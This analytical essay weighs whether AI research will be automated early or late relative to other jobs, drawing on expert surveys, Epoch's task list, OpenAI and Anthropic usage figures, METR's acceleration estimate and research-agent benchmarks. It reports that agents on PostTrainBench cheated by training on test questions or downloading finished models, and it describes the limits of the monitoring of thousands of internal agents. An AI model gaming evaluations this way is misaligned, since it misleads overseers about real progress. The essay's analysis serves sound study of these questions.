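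A company with a new idea for training frontier models can test it cheaply on a small model, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier. The full test is a large training run, which can take three months or more. A company that did these runs one after another would get at most about four results a year, far fewer than a model gets when it practises coding.

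The strongest evidence of faster research has a similar limitation. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, suspects that human researchers very often specify these tasks. Someone has to turn a vague aim into a task with a score before AI can practise it. OpenAI's agents are not yet good at this. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models.

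AI systems can also score well by cheating, as they sometimes do. Even when results are easy to measure, a task can still be hard. Software for running models for users is fairly easy to test for speed and correct output, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of the tasks that involved writing it.

Defenders can reply that good ideas eventually lead to measurable results. Paleka expects companies to apply reinforcement learning to the whole sequence from idea to code, experiment and result, despite the delay. Companies could also shorten the delay by hiding the result of a past experiment, asking a model to predict it and scoring the prediction immediately. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI already predicts better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. However, past experiments cover only ideas that someone chose to test, so they may be a poor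 guide to ideas unlike any that were tested.

Better extrapolation would also help. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. If it did, small experiments would provide a trustworthy score for more decisions.

Paleka also answers that companies can gain a great deal without automating taste. If AI writes the code, runs the experiments and catches the errors, researchers can test their ideas much sooner. This is a good reason to expect faster research, but it does not show that AI research will be fully automated before most other jobs. An AI company might have machines do 95% of its research work and still depend on a few people to choose the experiments, just as an accounting firm might depend on a few partners to approve accounts that AI has prepared. In that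 case AI research would be no closer to full automation than accounting.

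## The view that AI research will be automated late

AI might automate research only after most other work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for this order in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think people are probably wrong to expect AI to "first automate science, then automate everything else". "Late" refers to research's place in the order, not a date, so someone who expects AI to be able to do every job by 2035 can still hold that research will be among the last to be automated.

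### What a researcher's job requires

Erdil and Barnett expect that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job well, it will already be able to do a wide range of more routine jobs. Research looks like an early candidate for automation because it seems to consist mainly of abstract reasoning, such as forming hypotheses, analysing data, writing code and doing mathematics, and AI models are already good at much of this. But Erdil and Barnett argue that a researcher must also carry a complex project through over a long period, keep track of a great deal of information, work with other people, operate software made for humans and, in many fields, handle equipment.

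Their main example is the medical scientist. The US Labor Department's occupational database lists 14 tasks for this job, and Erdil and Barnett judged whether each could be done with only linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities. They answered yes for six, including writing articles, applying for grants and teaching. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures, was among the six. The six make up 43% of the tasks, or 40% when weighted by the database's importance scores.

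Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, a language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, need complex computer use, or need someone to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves physical work and what they call advanced agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without supervision.

This evidence is rough. Erdil and Barnett describe their labels as guesses, and some are debatable. For example, they count advising health departments on safety standards as abstract reasoning, although it involves coordinating with people. They also labelled only research occupations, which is a bigger problem. They expect AI to replace retail workers, estate agents and IT professionals earlier than researchers, but a shop assistant's tasks would probably fail the same test even more often than a medical scientist's.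 The labels show that automating research takes more than abstract reasoning, but not that automating other jobs takes less than automating research.

### Research without a laboratory

The argument is also weaker for AI research than for medicine. AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples, handle toxic materials or use electron microscopes, so at least three of the eight tasks that failed the test don't apply. But planning and directing studies, which also failed, has a close counterpart in AI research. So the argument applies to AI research only where it concerns long projects, computer use and coordination with colleagues.

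Those requirements are demanding, but none of them involves a robot. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, however, most American jobs include work that people cannot do from home. The argument therefore supports at most the claim that AI will be able to do most *computer-based* jobs before it can do AI research. To extend that claim to most jobs of every kind, Erdil and Barnett would also have to assume that capable and cheap robots will arrive before AI can do the research.

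*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) counts the design and manufacture of better hardware as part of AI research. Automating research in this sense would require machines that can run a chip factory, and it might well come after most other work is automated. But arguments about AI takeover often depend only on automating the software part, which the frontier companies do themselves.

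Computer-based jobs show some evidence of the broad, gradual progress that Erdil and Barnett expect. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030.

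However, success here means work of "minimally sufficient" quality. That is unlikely to be enough for frontier research, so AI that followed this trend could take over a lot of office work and still be a poor researcher. On the other hand, the tasks come from ordinary occupations, and an average over thousands of them could easily hide faster progress in the job that AI companies train their models hardest to do.

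### The claim runs the other way

Erdil and Barnett claim that AI able to do the whole of a researcher's job would also be able to do most other jobs. The inclusion claim is the converse, that AI able to do most jobs would also be able to do research. The converse does not follow from their claim, because research could be much harder for AI than most other jobs. If it is, AI could do most paid work for years while people went on doing the research.

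The two claims are compatible. Someone who accepts both must think AI will become able to do research at about the same time as most other jobs, which is the view that research is one more job. Erdil and Barnett instead expect a period when AI has taken over a large share of ordinary work but not yet research.

Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to disrupt labour markets and change public opinion before AI greatly accelerates science, which would give the public a warning. On their view, low unemployment today is some evidence that automated research is not close, whereas it is hardly evidence at all on the view that research will be automated first. But if employers are slow to adopt AI, it could become able to do most jobs, and then research, before unemployment rose much.

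Experts also disagree about whether ability at AI research would carry over to other work, as Erdil and Barnett assume it would. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe found this self-evident. Others thought AI would need costly data and adaptation for each new field.

Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement partly to sample efficiency, which is how much an AI system can learn from a small amount of data, and partly to how much a field depends on trial and error in which each experiment must wait for the last one's result. If AI needed large amounts of data and many slow trials to learn each new job, AI companies could automate their own research while AI remained unable to do many other jobs. Erdil and Barnett's claim would then be false for AI research, even if it were true for medicine.

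### Reasons research could still come early

Critics of Erdil and Barnett also give reasons to expect AI research to be automated early even among computer-based jobs. One is that AI researchers are highly paid. If the first AI systems that can replace a skilled worker are expensive to run, it will make sense to use them in the highest-paid jobs. A system that cost $300,000 a year, for example, would be cheaper than a researcher who earns $1 million but more expensive than a clerk who earns $45,000. Because feasibility depends on cost as well as ability, AI research could become feasible to automate before clerical work even if the same system were equally good at both.

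Another reason is that researchers can tolerate mistakes. A research group can discard 99 bad ideas if the hundredth is excellent, while a surgeon has to be reliable every time. AI that was occasionally brilliant and often wrong might be useful in research before people would trust it with surgery or payroll. Trying many ideas works best when each test takes little time and computing power. If each test takes up a large part of a company's computers for weeks, someone has to pick the good ideas beforehand, which requires research taste.

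Critics also point out that the law requires some kinds of work to be done by a person, while few such rules apply to AI research. These rules affect which work is actually automated but not which work AI could do, so they don't contradict Erdil and Barnett's claim about what AI will be *able* to do first.

Erdil and Barnett's economic figures have a similar limitation. They estimate that private and public research together account for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity from 1988 to 2022. They add that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. These figures give reason to expect large profits from automating ordinary work. But a government that wants a military advantage may care more about AI research than about how much research contributes to economic growth. The size of a market is also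 weak evidence of how hard the work is to automate.

### A few tasks that resist

AI research could also be automated late because a small part of it is hard to automate and keeps people in the job. Experts considered this, among other possibilities, at a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *When AI Builds AI* reports on the workshop, whose participants came from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society.

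The simplest version uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. Suppose that people need a share *h* of the original working time for tasks that AI cannot do, and that AI does everything else *s* times as fast. If the steps follow one another, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

If *h* is 10% and AI is 100 times as fast at the rest, research goes about 9 times as fast. If AI does the rest instantly, research still goes only 10 times as fast, because nothing gets finished until people do the remaining tenth, which takes all their working time.

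Toner and colleagues call another version the "expanding pie". In this version, as AI takes over some tasks, further progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. By 2030, AI could do every research task on a list drawn up in 2025, and people could still be central to research because the work had changed. The share of present tasks that an AI company reports having automated would not measure this change.

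Past automation of research gives the argument some support. Erdil and Barnett note that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have already taken over parts of the work without producing an explosion of discoveries. Some tasks in AI research also look hard to automate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

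Scientists also seem to keep some tasks for themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. When the AI carried out research work, they followed up on about a third of its outputs. But how academics choose to use a chatbot may differ from what the best AI could do inside a frontier company.

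Other experts at the workshop expected AI to automate even the tasks that resist automation. In their model, AI takes over more and more of the research, each advance speeds up the next, and the faster research soon removes whatever was holding it back. In a less dramatic variant, AI still takes over a growing share of the research, but diminishing returns make its abilities level off early. Slow progress alone would therefore not show that AI had stopped taking over research tasks.

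Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to highly automated research or a plateau while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues found that each group had assumptions that let it explain away evidence for the other side. For example, models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer.

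People who expect AI research to be automated early and people who expect it to be automated late could also disagree about what a rise in the share of research tasks done by AI means. The first group would say that each automated task makes the next one easier to automate. The second would say that companies had automated the tasks that are unusually easy to define and check, and that the hard ones were still ahead. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 frontier companies were close to handing over the execution of research work completely. This is strong evidence against the view that execution will be automated late, but both groups could have predicted it.

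To track progress, Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder. Engineering is at the bottom, followed by running experiments, then proposing and interpreting them, and finally setting the direction of research. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that little evidence of progress on those rungs may appear until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs and whom AI companies hire. A company that laid off junior engineers and hired more research scientists would presumably expect to automate engineering soon and the scientists' work later.

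Some AI research tasks may stay hard to automate for a long time, but other jobs have such tasks too. A lawyer has to win a client's trust, and a manager has to settle disputes between colleagues. AI research will be automated after most other work only if its hardest tasks take longer to automate than the hardest tasks in most other jobs, and neither Amdahl's law nor the expanding pie gives a reason to think they will.

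### What AI researchers have forecast about their own job

AI researchers have often predicted that their own job will be among the last to be automated. The research group AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those in the earlier surveys.

The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), drew replies from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A subset of them forecast when machines could do particular occupations better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. The dates for AI researchers were much later, as the breakdown by the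 region where respondents had studied as undergraduates shows.

| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations | 131 | 169 | 104 |

In every region, respondents expected AI to replace surgeons at least three decades before it replaced AI researchers. However, the exact dates are not very reliable. The Asian group's forecast for AI researchers is later than its forecast for all occupations, which is impossible because AI researcher is one of those occupations.

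The method may explain part of this. Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a year. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. Some respondents gave probabilities only for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead, so any date a century away depends, for them, on the shape of the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

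Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents about the same four jobs, and then asked them to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of "Life, Physical, and Social Science" with 77 and "Healthcare Practitioners and Technical" with 56.

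These answers support the late view only weakly. The category includes many jobs besides AI research, and the 91 answers came from less than an eighth of the 774 people who went on to forecast the automation of all occupations. Respondents had also just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of that job. People may overrate the difficulty of their own profession because they know its hard parts better than those of other jobs.

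### Two definitions, seventy years apart

The surveys asked about the automation of all work in two ways. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The two sets of forecasts differ by more than half a century.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
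|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the dates for the two, 2047 and 2116, should be nearly the same. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two dates can't both accurately describe what the profession believes.

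Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. The word "occupation" may have made people think of physical work in a way that "task" did not. Thinking first about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, may also have made full automation seem more distant. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for a catastrophe.

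Respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions specified "feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) misreads the survey in this way, describing the date for all occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The gap matters here because the 2016 forecast for AI researchers (80 to 124 years) comes from the questions about occupations, which drew much later dates. The difference between it and the forecast for all tasks (45 years) therefore does not show that respondents expected machines to do everything else decades before AI research. The fair comparison is with the other occupations in the same set, and respondents still placed AI research well after truck driving, retail and surgery. Because none of those three is a computer-based job, the comparison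 does not show where respondents would have placed AI research among jobs such as accounting.

### Why the older forecasts are history

The newest of these surveys is already dated. AI Impacts published it in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey probably underrepresents staff of frontier companies, because it drew its sample from conferences where these companies publish less and less.

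In the 2023 round, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, and to replicate one within 12. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has since come up with research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshop papers are easier to get accepted than main-conference papers, so this does not settle whether the forecast was right, but 19 years now looks long. Chan and colleagues also say that in 2023 the best systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, and that the best systems can now complete some that take hours or days.

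More recent opinion puts automated AI research much closer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would become better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would happen after that. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said that AI able to accelerate its own development already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. The poll is small, and accelerating research is much easier than doing all of it.

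Staff at an AI company also expect their own work to change sooner than other workers expect theirs to. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and American workers how much of their present job AI could do by 2030. Over half of the staff said 80% or more, but only 5% of the workers did. This is weak evidence against the order in the 2016 survey, because each group judged only its own job and Anthropic's staff are more optimistic about AI in general. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Asking the same people about both kinds of work would test the order better. An employee who expects AI to be able to do 80% of their present job may also still expect to be needed for the rest.

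## How much of an AI researcher's work machines do now

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research machines do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to its products and systems in May 2026. Three months later, by Anthropic's own rating, Claude "led" only 26% of the company's AI research and development. These figures are compatible because writing code is only one part of the job, and a model can write most of a project's code without carrying the project to completion.

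### The parts of the job

Epoch AI's task list of June 2026 divides the research process into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them to colleagues. Each category is split into subcategories, and the full list has more than sixty tasks. Those under "Run", for example, include watching training runs for signs of trouble, restoring them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of computers working, and keeping the models customers use available.

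Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who wrote the list, divided a task whenever machines might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They drew finer distinctions where a task requires some taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. This helps identify the work that remains for people, but the number of automated tasks is a poor guide to the time saved. A company could automate fifty of the tasks and save its researchers only a few hours a week if they spend most of their time on the others.

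The authors rated each task from 0 to 5 by their own judgement, and they call the ratings quite subjective. Epoch AI published the list in a newsletter whose posts represent only their authors' views. The authors also point out that machines may not need to do everything on the list. For example, people write memos to summarise results for colleagues, but AI systems might have other ways to share findings. A company might therefore be able to do without its researchers before every task reached 5, because some of the tasks would no longer be needed.

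Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents to be able to turn a researcher's plain-language description into working code and experiments within five years, which might automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

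OpenAI has since used Epoch AI's categories to classify the text its researchers' coding agents produced between January and August 2026. The agents' output grew in every category, and the pattern resembles what Owen's interviewees expected.

| Kind of work | Expectation in 2024 | OpenAI's agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing research code | Easier to automate | The largest use in January, and larger since |
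| Debugging and technical help | Easier to automate | Marked increase |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier to automate, but may need high reliability | Marked increase |
| High-level planning | Harder to automate | Still a minimal part of agents' output |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a research plan may fill a page while the code to carry it out fills thousands of lines. Planning would be a small part of the output even if agents did all of it. Similarly, Owen's interviewees said that high-level planning takes up relatively little of researchers' time but is crucial to a project's productivity.

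The two optimists were more accurate about speed than the two pessimists. Their five years would have ended in 2029, and OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026. People still had to define the intern's tasks and often step in, however.

Technical help is one area where machines seem to have replaced some human work as well as speeding it up, though not necessarily anyone's whole job. OpenAI's researchers post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they ask those questions instead. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with failing experiments report lower attendance. One team has stopped holding them and now works on other improvements.

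### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI has measured how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day.

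For every eight-hour day that people in the organisation worked, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For example, a researcher might set four agents to work on the same bug and keep only one solution. The time all four spent would count towards the total, even though a person might have fixed the bug in an hour.

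Success rates come closer to measuring what agents contribute. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's figure does not distinguish between interventions that were brief clarifications and those that kept the task from failing. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, since calculating a success rate requires knowing which tasks succeeded, but it probably removed many of the open-ended tasks that are hardest for agents.

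OpenAI estimated in November that agents completed 35% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, whereas the September figure is a share of only the successful tasks. The two figures are compatible. For instance, if agents succeeded at 70% of the tasks and people intervened in half of those successes, agents would have completed 35% of all the tasks without help. Comparing the figures directly could therefore make a change of denominator look like a change in ability.

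### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses Epoch AI's scale to measure the level of automation across the company's research and development. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads" while a person supervises.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, which is full autonomy.

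News reports give different starting points for the rise in the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that the share was "effectively nothing" at the start of the year, while Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, covers a chart that begins in August 2025. These accounts agree if the share stayed close to zero until February, in which case almost all of the rise took place within six months. Ghaffary also writes that Claude collaborates on about 90% of staff's work. That figure includes the 26% that Claude leads, so Claude collaborates without leading on roughly 64%.

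Anthropic produced the ratings with its own models, using internal records that included Slack messages. This method covers far more work than interviews could, but Claude was in effect rating itself. The records also capture agents' work better than people's, because an agent logs nearly everything it does, while two researchers who abandon a bad idea over lunch may leave no record. The index may therefore miss some of the human contribution, especially to decisions.

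The index divides work at a threshold, so a modest improvement in Claude can push many similar tasks over it at once. If Claude needed close direction on thousands of coding tasks in February and only general supervision in August, all of them would move from level 3 to level 4. A rise from under 1% to 26% therefore does not mean that Claude became 26 times as good at research.

The share can also rise because machines take on new work. Suppose that people lead 100 tasks, and that cheap agents then make it worthwhile to do 35 more, such as extra tests that nobody would have had time for. If Claude leads all 35, it leads 26% of the 135 tasks, although people still lead every task they led before. How far this explains Anthropic's figure depends on how the index weights the work. Participants in the Georgetown workshop described this kind of growth as an "expanding pie", which can keep people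 in the job but can also raise the machines' share.

Supervision at level 4 can also be distant. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked all their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, and researchers review results separately. But there are so many agents that people cannot follow most of their work step by step.

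### An outside look at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed staff and saw test results for unreleased models and data on training and computing power. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, it calculated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and an overall range of 1.3 to 3.

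METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It also found that Anthropic's researchers used Claude mainly as an assistant, not as a replacement. In summarising METR's conclusion, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). So AI can greatly speed up research while the company still depends on its researchers.

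A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the ratings are shares of researchers' time, and that human time is what limits progress. If Claude reduced the time people spend on the 26% it leads to zero and had no effect on anything else, research would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling would have to come from work that people still direct. For example, people might spend a quarter of their former time on the work Claude leads, about half on the 64% where it collaborates, and as long as before on the remaining 10%:

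0.26 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.52 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.50.

Research would then take half as much human time, though people would still be involved in all of it. The speeds in this example are invented, and scarce computing power could make the real gain smaller.

METR's estimate has weaknesses, some of which METR named. Anthropic's benchmark index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, people who look only at released models may underestimate the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent internal models were included.

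Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others a roadmap. METR was free to share its main conclusions, so the public has an independent opinion but little of the evidence behind it.

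The staff's estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. An employee may well write code 12 times as fast, but the company's models do not improve at that rate, because the code still has to wait for experiments, reviews and decisions. People also tend to judge such gains badly. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for drawing conclusions from a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

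In the same review, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's November estimate suggests that this is now happening.

### Research without help

Agents that work alone show more clearly what machines can do without researchers. They do best when the answer already exists. The benchmark CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but in this task someone else has already chosen the question, the method and the evidence.

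*PostTrainBench* (2026) leaves more to the agent. It gives an agent a base model, which has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to be a useful assistant, and asks the agent to train the model to do well on a particular test. The agent has ten hours on one high-end graphics processor and can search the web, collect data and run any experiments it chooses. In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent reached an average score of 23.2%, while versions trained by the models' developers reached 51.1%.

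The developers had the advantage of whole teams and much more computing power, but the agents had an easier task, because they could train for a single test while the developers wanted models that were good at many things. In one such narrow case, an agent's model scored 89% at using software tools and the developer's version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model. This is a serious fault in a researcher, because a company that did not notice would think it had made an improvement when it hadn't.

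Neither benchmark requires an agent to answer an open research question and write up the findings. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the agents' results in both cases. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model.

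Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. NeurIPS rejects roughly three quarters of submissions, and at that rate two human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The judges had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have favoured their own approach. The study does show that the agents succeeded at the engineering but still did not produce an acceptable paper. That finding is more useful than the two rejections alone, because many of the companies' figures mainly reflect engineering.

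### The rest of paid work

Tests of other paid work also give very different results depending on the tasks they use. In autumn 2025, the best model in GDPval matched or beat the professionals in 47.6% of cases. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), published at about the same time by researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural designs, animations and data analyses. Evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept the best agent's work on 2.5% of the projects.

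The freelance projects were larger than GDPval's tasks, typically taking a person more than eleven hours, and many involved several kinds of files. Both scores also predate the models behind Anthropic's 26%, and newer models have caught up with the professionals in GDPval. Still, someone could have cited the 47.6% to argue that AI was about to take over remote work, or the 2.5% to argue that it wasn't.

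Most evidence from the workplace is about how people use AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic found that AI can be useful in at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in early 2025. Slightly more users worked with Claude on a task than had it do the whole task.

Another Anthropic measure, "observed exposure", combines estimates of what AI could do in each occupation with records of how people actually use Claude. The Decoder reports that programmers and customer service workers are the most exposed. Unemployment in the affected occupations had not risen, but there were early warning signs among young workers.

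AI research at Anthropic therefore uses AI much more than the average job does. Much of the work is programming, which alone would put it ahead of jobs such as hospital administration. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites figures showing that 47% of developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

Anthropic's staff also have advantages that most workers lack. They use the newest models before anyone else, know how those models fail, and can change the company's software to suit the models. A bookkeeper with the same access and a team of engineers to help might hand over far more work than bookkeepers do now. The figures are therefore better evidence that AI research is being automated earlier than other work than that it can be automated earlier.

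### Why the numbers do not share a scale

The figures of 26% for AI research, 47.6% for office work and 2.5% for freelance work can't be compared as rates of automation, because test scores, usage figures and replacement rates can change independently. A test score is a success rate on tasks that somebody chose and described in advance. Usage depends on price, habit and company policy as well as ability, and people often use tools that save them only a little time. Replacement requires that a company can do without a person, and one unreliable step in the work can prevent that.

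Agents could score 90% on an accounting firm's tasks and run all day while partners still have to approve the accounts. The same could be true at an AI company where researchers still choose the experiments. We therefore couldn't tell from high scores or heavy use which of the two jobs machines will take over completely first.

Machines took over much of the implementation in AI research before they took over most other paid work, as people who expect AI research to be automated first would predict. This is evidence against any forecast that AI research as a whole would remain largely untouched until late. It is only weak evidence against the view that a few hard tasks will keep people in the job. It also does not support the inclusion claim, because the companies built and adapted their agents for programming, and AI has not yet taken over most paid work.

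### Better evidence

Chan and colleagues, who wrote before either company published its figures, note that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering rather than choosing ideas. They propose measures for companies, governments and independent researchers to track, and recommend using them together because each one can be misleading.

One measure is how researchers divide their time. If agents had taken over implementation, researchers would spend fewer hours on code and more on choosing experiments or checking results. Independent groups could help by building time-tracking software to collect this data. The data would also show whether the remaining human work was shrinking or new tasks were filling the hours that AI had saved.

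Another measure is the number of researchers a company employs. If it fell while the company's models kept improving, that would be strong evidence that machines were replacing researchers. A rise would be harder to interpret, because a company whose researchers had become twice as productive might want more of them. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the capital share, the proportion of research spending that goes to things like computers rather than staff. This share should rise if machines replaced researchers, but it would also rise if the company bought more chips. A rising capital share together with a falling headcount would be more convincing than either alone.

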